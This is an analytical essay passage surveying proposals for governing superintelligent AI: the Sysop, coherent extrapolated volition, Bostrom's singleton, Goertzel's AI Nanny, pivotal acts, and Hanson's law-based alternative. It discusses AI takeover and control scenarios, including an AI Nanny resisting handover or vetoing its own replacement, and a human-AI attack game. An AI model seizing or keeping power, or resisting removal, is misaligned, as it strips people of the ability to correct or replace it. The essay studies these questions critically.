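In the 2001 proposal, the first superintelligence would decide for itself whether the world needed a Sysop, so a great deal depended on its criteria. Yudkowsky (2004) replaced his earlier account of those criteria in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposing that the AI follow what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Other people worried more about how long an AI would rule. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian with a 200-year term, and people around MIRI discussed an AI that would do one job and then stop.

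Yudkowsky thought choosing a goal for the AI was easier than building an AI that could pursue any chosen goal without wiping everyone out, and he feared people would enjoy arguing about the easier problem too much. Members of the SL4 list who wanted to speculate about what coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would decide had to donate to the institute first. A $10 donation let them do so for 48 hours, and a $1,000 donation let them continue until the Singularity.

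### Extrapolating one person's wishes

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To *extrapolate* Fred's volition is to predict what he would choose if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further together with everyone else.

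The diamond needs only the first of these conditions. Yudkowsky explains the wish to be a better person with an example in which Fred plans to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition. Yudkowsky includes the condition about growing up together because people form their views in company. A prediction of what Fred would become alone in a padded cell would miss whatever other people do to make him kinder.

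Yudkowsky names three ways such predictions become unreliable. *Spread* means that nobody can tell what Fred would choose. *Muddle* means that his wishes contradict one another, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today. He would accept a short-distance result as soon as he heard the explanation, while a long-distance one would make no sense to him.

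Yudkowsky did not think people should extrapolate one another's wishes very far, because humans predict badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives to help them. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should leave it there, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought different precautions applied to an AI. That is reasonable for an AI that predicts well and has no urge to interfere, but Fred can't check either condition when it overrules him.

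### Acting where wishes agree

*Coherence* is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, provided that the wishes are clear and predictable and no strong disagreement counters them. A majority may not be enough. Yudkowsky says that a firm wish of 10% of humanity might counter a mild, muddled wish of 60%, so each firm wish would have to weigh about six times as much as each mild one.

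He meant the AI to find out what humanity wants, so he wanted it to act only where it found coherence. If people would still disagree after all that extra knowledge and thought, then humanity doesn't want anything in particular on that subject, and any answer the AI came up with would not be humanity's. The AI should instead leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

He also thought the AI should need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have.

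Yudkowsky gives no formula, but an invented example shows how this could work. In a town of a hundred people, the AI scores each plan by subtracting the number of people whose extrapolated wishes oppose it from the number whose wishes favor it. It carries out plans that score +80 or above and blocks those that score −40 or below.

The council wants to treat the reservoir with a chemical that kills mosquitoes. 60 people support the plan and 40 oppose it, but none of them knows that the chemical would damage their children's hearing. If they knew, 4 would support the plan and 96 would oppose it, a score of −92, so the AI blocks it despite its current majority support.

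The town also disagrees, by 55 to 45, about building houses on a meadow. Everyone already knows the facts, but some people care more about housing and others about open land. After extrapolation the split is 52 to 48, a score of +4, and the AI does not intervene. If 75 people would want the AI to build a concert hall and 25 would not, the score is +50. That isn't enough for the AI to build it, although −50 would be enough for it to stop somebody else from building one.

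Staying out isn't quite neutral for the AI, because the town then has to decide what to do with the meadow by its usual methods. If those make building difficult, the people who want open land win without the AI's help.

Yudkowsky revised part of this two days after writing it. If every change needs broad agreement, people may never be able to replace the programmers' first version, so he thought a strong enough win should perhaps be able to rewrite the whole procedure without a compromise. He also no longer insisted that the rules about coherence and influence belonged in the first version. The requirement of agreement is therefore less firm in his text than most summaries of CEV suggest.

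He meant CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a procedure that would first work out what procedure people would want in its place. The answer could be a constitution, a legislature, another AI or nothing, in which case the AI would switch itself off. If people kept CEV for a while, he imagined it choosing a few background rules that worked like laws of nature and that anyone could learn. This looks a lot like the Sysop, but he had become less strict about consent. He now described himself as a former "protected memory" libertarian who had once ruled out even the smallest touch without permission, and said he was no longer sure.

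The arrangement would last only until people had grown up enough to govern by direct vote. He saw no need for a separate rule to end it, because the AI would follow people's actual votes once those matched their volitions. But the AI would make that comparison, so it would also judge when people were ready to govern themselves.

### Why not the programmers, the voters or a government?

Yudkowsky strongly opposed programming an AI with "Four Great Moral Principles". Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI given ten of them, even perfectly, would ignore the rest. It might keep everyone safe but take away their liberty because nobody had included liberty. He also thought that the programmers deserved no more say than anyone else.

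Yudkowsky supports this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda. Suppose some terrorists are clever enough to build a safe superintelligence and careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in their position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. They could only tell him not to trust his present opinions, to extrapolate what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world. Yudkowsky proposes to follow that advice himself.

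This is a good argument for including everyone, but a weaker one for extrapolation. The terrorists accept it because they expect further thought to lead everyone to Islam, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect that. At least one side will be badly disappointed, and might then wish it had fought over the program.

He rejected immediate direct voting because people's decisions often don't match their volitions, as with Fred and the boxes. He doesn't discuss giving the AI to an existing government, but the same arguments count against it. A government is one faction among many, and even an elected one depends on what voters decide today. But voters can remove an elected government when they find that it has misunderstood them, and CEV gives them no comparable power.

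Another option was to let the AI serve each person's extrapolated wishes separately. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good eventual arrangement but a bad starting point, because a collective procedure could choose to become an individual one, while an individual one could not change the rules between people. He also worried that an AI extrapolating only from the mind of a six-month-old, which contains no wish to become an adult, might produce some kind of super-infant.

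### The Last Judge

A *Last Judge* is a person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI begins to act irrevocably and either approves or vetoes it. Yudkowsky was not certain that the AI would need one. He ruled out requests for particular changes because anyone who could make them would be choosing the future for everybody else.

A programming team could get round this by trying one procedure after another until the judge liked the result. Yudkowsky allowed about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future ($\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$). Sixteen attempts would give the team four bits, and he thought a team that needed so many was incompetent even if it saved the world.

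The judge's job would also be very hard. Yudkowsky imagined an American of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led there. He was sure that something about any good future would horrify us. The judge would therefore have to tell a moral disaster from a moral improvement he could not yet appreciate, and he would see only what the AI predicted. If the AI's model of people were wrong, the preview could be wrong in the same way, and nobody could veto the result after the judge approved it.

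### Whose minds, and do they agree?

CEV begins with the people alive when it starts. Yudkowsky would let their extrapolated majority decide whether others, such as chimpanzees, should count in the next round. One objection is that those left out depend on the generosity of those included. He replies that if the programmers drew the line, it would stay where they drew it. That is a fair answer for chimpanzees, but he admits that the majority could also remove people who already count. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, who would then have no say in whether they were readmitted.

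The selfish 80% might also permit the hell polises that the Sysop was meant to prevent, since these would not harm the voters. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". He refused to write a bill of rights against it because he thought that he would be taking over the world by doing so, and that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He preferred to rely on the Last Judge.

He expected people to agree more than they do now, because some disagreements are about facts and others come from not having thought long enough or from impulses that people would rather not have. He also kept his 2001 argument that selfish wishes cancel out while altruistic ones add up, and extended it to hatred and love. But hatred cancels out only when it is mutual and roughly equal. If nearly everyone despised the same small minority, their hatred would add up. Extrapolation might remove that hatred,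 but not because it cancelled out.

Yudkowsky's later summary of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, claims rather little agreement among humans, such as that nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips. A reader commenting on a related discussion, *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, likewise pointed out that no one expects humanity to agree on vanilla or chocolate. If people agree only on things this basic, CEV would do little except prevent disasters. That might suit Yudkowsky, who hoped for "emergency first aid" and thought people should do the rest themselves.

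Predicting billions of people raises another problem, because a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person. Yudkowsky thought less detail might be enough. An AI could be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something, even if it couldn't predict any one of them well. But he also worried that an AI that avoided simulating conscious people might get some moral questions systematically wrong, including the question of what counts as a conscious simulation.

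Somebody still has to choose the procedure. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting points might lead to different results, each the best by its own standard, and he didn't mind as long as they were all nice places to live. He compared the programmers' influence on the future to a bird chirping at their window. This understates their role, because a programmer who decides how much a firm wish outweighs a mild one can guess quite well who will gain, while a bird can't foresee its effect on the program.

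By the time of Arbital's summary, Yudkowsky recommended CEV only to people who were "extremely confident" that they could align an AI with complicated goals. Nobody had that confidence, and he turned to simpler tasks for a first AI.

### The singleton

Bostrom considered the question more generally in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which a journal published in 2006. He defined a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

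A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or an uploaded human who had taken over the world. Bostrom also includes a self-enforcing moral code, which would be a singleton without a ruler if everyone followed it and it was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world. If followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, and everyone can see who follows the code, others may find it worthwhile to join until everyone has.

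All of these could solve global coordination problems. They could end arms races, stop a race into space that used up resources everyone might have shared, or prevent the first owner of a powerful technology from seizing most of the wealth. But if a singleton goes bad, everything goes bad with it, and the remedies that exist today would be missing. When one country ruins its economy now, people can leave, neighbours can intervene, and foreign examples can encourage reformers. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it as a precaution, but this would help only while the singleton remained good.

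He thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, because humans had gone from bands to chiefdoms, then states, then international organisations. He also thought surveillance and mind control might make one permanent. The concept is useful here because a singleton has the highest authority but doesn't have to be an AI. It also leaves open whose values the singleton would follow.

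In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts AIs by how they would work. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to act in the world to pursue broad and perhaps very long-term goals. Both the Sysop and an AI that implemented CEV would be sovereigns.

Unlike an oracle or a genie, a sovereign holds authority itself. A genie's commander holds the authority, and is a singleton if nobody can resist the genie. The people who question an oracle keep formal authority, though a government that always followed its oracle's advice would have very little authority in practice. A genie can also be hard to distinguish from a sovereign, because a command to keep the peace until further notice could put it in charge for centuries.

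### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, thought that nobody had any idea how to build Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. He wanted something weaker to protect people from their own technology in the meantime. The Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI whose abilities are about as broad as a human's, and it would be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a huge number of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in people's homes. Its goals would include:

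- a strong inhibition against changing its goals;
- a strong inhibition against changing its own intelligence rapidly;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, housing and computers;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
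- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- a mandate to listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel argued that people could not stop technology and that human regulators were too slow to keep up with it. He also argued that it would let small groups do more and more damage with less money and intelligence. Bostrom later made a similar case in his "vulnerable world" argument. Goertzel thought a permanent ban would be undesirable even if it worked. He said that he hated bosses and that his own proposal irritated him, but he felt much the same about government and didn't want to abolish it.

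He also claimed that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* cites a paper in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggest that programmers would have to solve most, if not all, of the same problems for both. Goertzel's design avoids one big problem, keeping an AI's goals intact while it makes itself vastly more intelligent. But the Nanny would still have to understand what counts as an involuntary death and what a strong majority would oppose, so Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to be right about most of the other problems.

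### Could anyone make it leave?

Goertzel chose the name because a nanny looks after children only until they have grown up. But his Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than back to the people it had looked after, so humans would not necessarily be in charge again even if everything went to plan.

Humans also could not enforce the handover. Officials and soldiers can stop obeying a president who loses an election and refuses to leave, but the Nanny's robots could not disobey it. Its mandate to suppress threatening technologies would also cover most of what its opponents might use against it. It would leave only because its programmers had made leaving one of its goals.

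Goertzel thought that was enough. Like Yudkowsky, he believed that power corrupts only humans. Even if that rules out greed, a perfectly loyal Nanny could have other reasons to stay in power. After two centuries without disease or poverty, a strong majority might oppose the handover, and then one of its goals would require it to step down while another would require it to stay. The Nanny might also conclude that its successor would be worse at preventing involuntary deaths. The design doesn't specify which goal takes priority.

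Replacing the Nanny is also a problem. Somebody has to develop a more intelligent AI while the Nanny is stopping people from developing technologies that threaten its work. The Nanny would presumably have to approve the project, so it would decide whether there is an acceptable replacement for itself.

Goertzel's answers make the length of the Nanny's term less clear. The mandate's wording, "within 200 years", allows an early handover, but he accepts that if people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. If they had not solved it after 200, they could launch the Nanny again. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, his 2012 journal paper on the same idea, he also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

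What if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch? His whole answer is "Oops."

He preferred an open, international and democratic project, partly so that no developer could install a secret override. He also relied on the developers' fear that someone would capture and torture them for the password. That fear would probably make them cautious, but he didn't consider an override known to a democratic body, which is the most obvious way to remove a Nanny.

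### One act and no ruler

A *pivotal act* avoids the problem of removal by giving the AI only one job. Yudkowsky's original definition, which *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes, covers any action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". People now mostly use the term for an action, taken with an AI's help, that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. The usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. (A gentler one is to upload fifty researchers and run them at ten thousand times normal speed, so that each gets ten thousand years of thinking done in a single year.)

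A single decisive act is attractive because the AI doesn't need to understand everything people value. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, says he isn't asking for perfect goals or total agreement with human values, because even "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" is more than current techniques can deliver. But he doesn't believe the act could be mild. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes him arguing that anything weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop the next company from destroying the world six months later.

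In Bostrom's terms the AI is a genie, and it governs nothing once it has finished its task. That is true of the researchers who think very fast, but less clear for destroying the GPUs, because factories can make new ones. The AI would have to destroy the factories too, come back whenever somebody rebuilt them, or leave someone else in charge of preventing that. A single act can substitute for a government only if its effects last, and a ban on a technology usually doesn't last without enforcement.

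In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) disagrees with those who would plan such an act. He accepts that AGI could kill everyone, and that if every project can continue after one has built a safe AGI, another will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first group therefore has to destroy its competitors' hardware. Well before it has AGI, he argues, the group will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

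He also thinks that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that means to attack all the others has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and they will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders and eventually with one another. Rivals will hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and race to build a powerful AI first. If the laboratory does build one, its staff will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them.

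Critch thinks humanity should have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but he thinks AI companies shouldn't be the ones to develop them.

One commenter answered that people who favour pivotal acts mostly agree about the drawbacks but don't expect the United Nations or anyone else to act in time. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. Soares (2022), in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, gives a similar reply to those who ask whether a few people should have so much control over the future. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but says that since there isn't one, the job falls to whoever happens to be there.

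That reply shows why somebody might be driven to a pivotal act, but it doesn't answer Critch's point about rivals. A company will still feel threatened by a rival's plan to attack it, even if the rival is acting out of distrust of the United Nations.

In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed dividing the work of achieving the same result among many states and companies. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of much better security across the internet and a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computer that seemed to be running a rogue AI. Different institutions would design, build and install the parts, so none would change the whole world by itself.

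Yudkowsky asked in the comments how "the world global dictatorship" that would run the devices would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He said that he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening these plans are, and that Critch's proposal seemed less frightening only because it was vaguer. Another reader asked what would happen if the rogue AI appeared to be in China or Russia.

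Critch offered the immune system only as a simplified illustration, but the questions are fair. Any arrangement that can disable a computer anywhere in the world is an authority of some kind, however many institutions built it. Spreading the work among institutions gives each a chance to refuse, which no one would have if a laboratory acted alone. Yudkowsky now wants governments to ban superintelligence by agreement, which brings him closer to Critch on who should act.

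### A constitution for superintelligence

Since 2025, people in the same circles have suggested writing a constitution for superintelligence before it exists. They worry that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only months, too little time to work out what the new AI ought to do. Anthropic had already trained its Claude models on a written constitution that drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. That early constitution was for chatbots and was mostly about harm to humans.

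The newer proposals are for a shorter, more general constitution, with concern for animals, AIs and any other beings that can suffer, as well as for people. They also suggest reasons that might persuade a superintelligence to preserve life on Earth even if it had no need of us. One is that it could never be sure that it wasn't in a simulation or being watched by something stronger, and preserving life here would take very little of its resources. If such arguments fail, the constitution could still call for a minimum of kindness towards the weak.

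| Version | Scope | Duration | Source of values | Means of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Matter and coercion wherever humans live | No fixed end | Preferences most humans share, as the AI understands them | The AI gives it up if it no longer expects good results |
| Yudkowsky's CEV | Whatever extrapolated wishes agree on | Until people can govern by direct vote | Everyone alive, extrapolated | Last Judge before the start; extrapolated wishes afterwards |
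| Bostrom's singleton | The highest level of decisions in the world | Possibly permanent | Open | Depends on the kind; no outside power can do it |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Dangerous technology, disease and scarcity | 200 years, perhaps renewed | The programmers' list, limited by what a strong majority would oppose | Its own goal of handing over to another AI |
| Pivotal act | One task | Until the task is done, if the effect lasts | Whoever gives the command | The operators give no further commands |
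| Constitution for superintelligence | The conduct of any superintelligence | Open | The drafters, with concern for non-humans too | Not settled |

A national constitution limits a government because judges, officials and voters can act when the government breaks it. A constitution for superintelligence has to work from inside the AI, through training or persuasion, and a few pages might not have much effect on a system that learns from much of what people have written. If the text did shape the AI's behavior, so would any mistakes in it. One draft from 2025, which DeepSeek's R1 model wrote from a fairly simple prompt, begins "We, the superintelligent entities". It is written in the name of those who would hold the power, and R1's human readers had to decide whether that was acceptable.

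## The objection from competition and dispersed power

Many of the people who first heard about the Sysop already had a theory of why nobody should run everything, drawn largely from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who won a Nobel Prize in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, his life's work was to explain spontaneous order, or order that nobody designs. In *Call To Libertarians*, Fred recalls that several early members of the extropians' list in Silicon Valley read Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit*, though he warns that he is writing from memory.

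### Why a planner would know too little

In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) applies the theory to transhumanist hopes. Cars, paintings and computer programs are constructed orders, because somebody planned them. Languages and markets are spontaneous orders, which people produce by following common rules while pursuing their own ends. More argues that people can't plan an order too complex for them to understand, while spontaneous orders have no such limit. He doesn't think spontaneous orders are always better, since some things, such as essays, need an author. He expects a free society to contain many planned organisations, but he objects to planning the society as a whole.

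When a government tries to plan an economy, people may not want to tell it what they know. Even those who are willing often can't, because much of a producer's success depends on tacit knowledge, such as a baker's feel for when the dough is ready. The figures planners do receive are late and full of errors, and More points out that governments keep revising their statistics after publishing them. A market doesn't need these reports. If the baker finds a cheaper way to make good bread, her prices show it, and her rivals and suppliers can respond without learning how she does it. Planners who abolish the market lose these prices, which they would need in order to plan. Norman Barry's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, which More lists in his bibliography, describes the repeated crises of planned economies as crises of information.

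More also relied on trial and error. He wanted people to experiment on themselves, found space habitats with different rules, and copy whatever worked. One of his examples is a computer tournament organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The programs played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Tit for Tat, a very simple program that begins by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, kept outscoring the others and gradually displaced them, without anyone having to know in advance that it was the best. An authority that sets the same basic rules for everyone can't run this kind of contest, so if its rules are bad, people have no better-run society to compare theirs with.

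It is unclear how much of this applies to a superintelligence. More based his claim that no amount of data processing would be enough for central planners on the record of government statisticians. An AI with sensors everywhere might learn a lot by watching the baker's hands. It could also use prices itself. More's essay describes proposals for software in which programs bid against one another for memory and disk space, and he expected future AIs to work partly this way.

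The Sysop was also never meant to plan production. It would protect people and their property, which somebody has to do in More's market too. More declined to say whether the job required a state, though he referred readers to Tom Bell and David Friedman, who thought it didn't. His argument works better against the Sysop's power to define the rules. Somebody has to decide whether smoke drifting over a fence violates the neighbour's property, or what a copied mind owns. Courts and legislatures have usually settled such questions case by case, often after getting them wrong. A follower of Hayek could object much more easily to Goertzel's Nanny, which has a mandate to end scarcity.

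Some extropians were less impressed by spontaneous order. When More remarked in 1996 that people found it hard to grasp, the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had trouble seeing why it was so central. Hanson later became the best-known critic of the idea that one AI would take over.

### The first reactions to the Sysop

In *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger called Axio recalls hearing Yudkowsky propose the Sysop to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001. They were amused and told him that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, even on silicon. This is one attendee's memory of an event more than twenty years earlier, so the details may be wrong, but the mailing-list archives contain many similar reactions.

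By September 2000 Eugen Leitl, a regular on the extropians' list, was "getting sick of" hearing how wonderful the Sysop would be. He asked how one mind could rule on events that were light-minutes or light-years apart, and how much computing it would need to predict a whole society and choose the best path for it. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted the Sysop to be friendly and preserve individual rights, not to create the best of all possible worlds. He expected its parts to disagree about their aims no more than they would disagree about arithmetic. His reply addresses the planning problem, but not quite the problem of distance. Parts with the same aims may still have different evidence, and a part near Jupiter would have to wait more than an hour for an answer from Earth, which is too long if it has to stop a murder.

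Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, gave the best version of the information objection in August 2001. He wrote that enlightened despots make bad rulers "because they cannot exist". They would need accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can get. An AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the whole of society. That would make it a large part of the society it was watching, so its own activity would need watching too. Whenever anything else became more complex, the AI would have to keep ahead. Either it would limit growth, or society would end up using most of its resources to monitor itself.

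Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute answered the same day. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things but doesn't limit what people build on top of it. He thought the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being in its territory. Once it had examined something new, it could store the "recipe" and recognise it next time. He expected this to be a fairly stable cost, like electricity or government.

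Much depends on what the Sysop would have to check. A Sysop with recipes for a thousand kinds of machine still wouldn't know from them what any two of the machines would do together, and there are 499,500 possible pairs, which favours Sandberg. But an airport guard looks for weapons without understanding every passenger's plans, and a Sysop that checked only what crossed the boundary of someone's property would have a similarly limited job. It would have more trouble with a slow poison, or with a lie that persuades someone to open the door.

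Sandberg also expected some threats to be undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing could establish whether they were dangerous. Atkins thought the Sysop could test anything smaller than itself by simulating it. But simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a program that has run harmlessly for a billion steps may cause harm on the next one. The Sysop would have to either forbid everything it couldn't prove safe or accept some risk.

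Sandberg preferred a society that kept growing and changing, in which disasters would happen but people would develop countermeasures. He worried that the Sysop might run into something that destroyed it, and that people would die with it because it had not let them spread out. Atkins called Sandberg's alternative gambling, and said he wouldn't like a catastrophe that killed even 100,000 people. A society can correct its mistakes in the way Sandberg described only if someone survives to learn from them, so his argument is good for economies but weaker for weapons that could kill everyone.

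In March 2001 Jim Fehlinger asked whether the Sysop's clients could leave for a universe of their own, or unanimously decide to get rid of it, if it ever went wrong. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would stop being a Sysop if the arrangement broke down, and people could then leave in a lifeboat. He didn't answer the question about a unanimous decision. People harmed by one of the Sysop's mistakes would have to wait for the AI to agree before they could do anything about it, whereas in a market or a democracy they can act without first convincing whoever made the mistake.

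### Perfect enforcement

Leitl stated the moral objection most strongly in June 2002, when he called absolute control and absolute enforcement "intrinsically evil", whoever was in charge. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw no moral difference between stopping a gunman with an error message and threatening him with life in prison, except that the threat works less well and frightens people. He also asked whether Leitl would really object to a ban on slavery because it was impossible to break.

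Slavery is an awkward example for Yudkowsky. In 1850, American federal law treated escaped slaves as property to be returned to their owners and made it illegal to help them. A perfect enforcer of that law would have sent back every escaped slave. Leitl objected more generally that people adapt their rules as they go, and that rigidly enforcing whatever they agree on at one time leads to stagnation.

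Yudkowsky replied that the AI would learn the process by which people improve their moral views, rather than a fixed list of rules, so its rules could improve as well. But disobedience has been part of that process. People broke bad laws, others saw that the results were better than they had feared, and opinion changed. The Sysop could perhaps predict all this without letting anyone try it, but then moral progress would depend on the quality of its predictions.

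Even on the SL4 list, Jeff Bone objected in December 2001 that nobody could define the "most perfect universe" in a way that everyone would accept. He feared that people would give up liberty for safety, as he thought Americans were doing after the September 11 attacks. Yet he was "rooting for" the institute and thought its plan was the best anyone had. When Yudkowsky pressed Leitl for an alternative, Leitl admitted that he didn't have a specific scenario.

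Yudkowsky had stopped promoting the idea by then. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," he told the extropians that same December. He thought people were unable to stop imagining a tribal chief who hands out favours, and he was tired of correcting them. He didn't say that the critics had persuaded him. He also announced in capital letters that the scenario had nothing to do with Singularitarianism, the institute or Friendly AI, and said it had been a prediction rather than a decision. According to Atkins, the institute had already removed nearly every mention of it from its website and now talked about a "Transition Guide". The new name made the proposal sound better, but a Transition Guide could still decide to become a Sysop.

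### Hanson's case for law

Hanson gave the critics a more definite alternative than Sandberg's self-correcting society, and Leitl had offered no scenario. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson describes a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed the main point. He argues that if you had to move to another country, you would probably look for a place where you could earn a living, buy what you needed and not worry about robbery, rather than choose by a survey of the inhabitants' values.

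He applies the same test to AIs. While they are about as capable as people, we should want them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because capable partners have more to offer. Once they are vastly more capable than us, we will be like pensioners choosing a country to retire to. We won't have much to sell, but we can live on our property if the AIs respect it. As long as they trade for what they want instead of stealing it, we don't need to care much what that is.

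The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that an AI, and every AI it created, would always have benign values. Hanson also thought law was more practical than this. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he called it easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforced contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. People have a great deal of experience with contracts but have never proved what their descendants will value.

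One answer is that shared values would be much better if we could get them. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares what you gain by trading with the world economy to what you would gain if that economy wanted above all to please you. The second gain would surely be larger, but Hanson could reply that nobody is offering us such an economy.

It is harder to explain why the AIs would keep respecting the pensioners' property. Hanson hopes they will use the same law among themselves as with us, in which case they would presumably hesitate to weaken it by robbing humans. But a legal system can protect its members well while hardly protecting outsiders. European settlers in America respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there. A reader of Hanson's post said that good law also has to prevent anyone from centralising power. The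 reader thought many competing AIs might do this by keeping one another in check, but a singleton would have nobody to check it.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) have since developed a legal version of Hanson's argument. They think humans and AIs are likely, under present law, to end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best strategy is to destroy or permanently disempower the other. They propose giving AIs some of the private rights that corporations have, including those to make contracts and hold property.

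A simple game shows why this could help. The numbers are invented, and the humans' payoff comes first:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. If contracts let the two sides trade, and trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5 for each, attacking a peaceful partner is no longer the better choice. But attacking is still better against someone who is about to attack. If each side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability $q$, keeping the peace is worth $5q$ and attacking is worth $4q + (1-q) = 3q+1$, so even with trade, peace is the better choice only if $q$ is above one half.

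The numbers also hold only if neither side is far ahead. If the AI could win so easily that attacking peaceful humans was worth 6 to it, it would attack despite the trade. Hanson's law, like Salib and Goldstein's contracts, works only if no AI can simply take what it wants.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky both posted to a discussion of Vinge's Singularity on the extropians' list in 1998. Their main debate came ten years later, and MIRI collected it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson starts with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can each help improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter most of the world's industries at once and dominate them. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this could work, and notes that at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in history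 have made a large and lasting difference to world economic growth.

Hanson thinks Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without taking over anything. Hanson doubts that a trip to the future to see modern software would have changed the outcome much, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and no single team has them all. This is close to Hayek's point about scattered knowledge, but applied to invention.

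Yudkowsky answered by asking how Engelbart differed from two earlier takeovers that succeeded, apparently the origin of life and the rise of the human brain. He attributed the difference to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's tools made his team more productive, but its members still had the same brains, a limit that a seed AI would not have.

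Yudkowsky had argued much the same in March 2000, in an exchange with den Otter, a subscriber who wanted to upload himself and keep control of his own future. Yudkowsky called upgrading "an inherently runaway process, and therefore inherently unsynchronized". He thought the first mind able to rewrite its own source code would at once see the need to write a Sysop before anyone else did, and even if it didn't, it would end up as the "One Power". He guessed that den Otter's plan had at most a 0.1% chance of working, and his own between 10% and 70%. When someone else in the thread preferred mutually assured destruction to a Sysop, Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't work for nanotechnology and "sure won't work for Minds".

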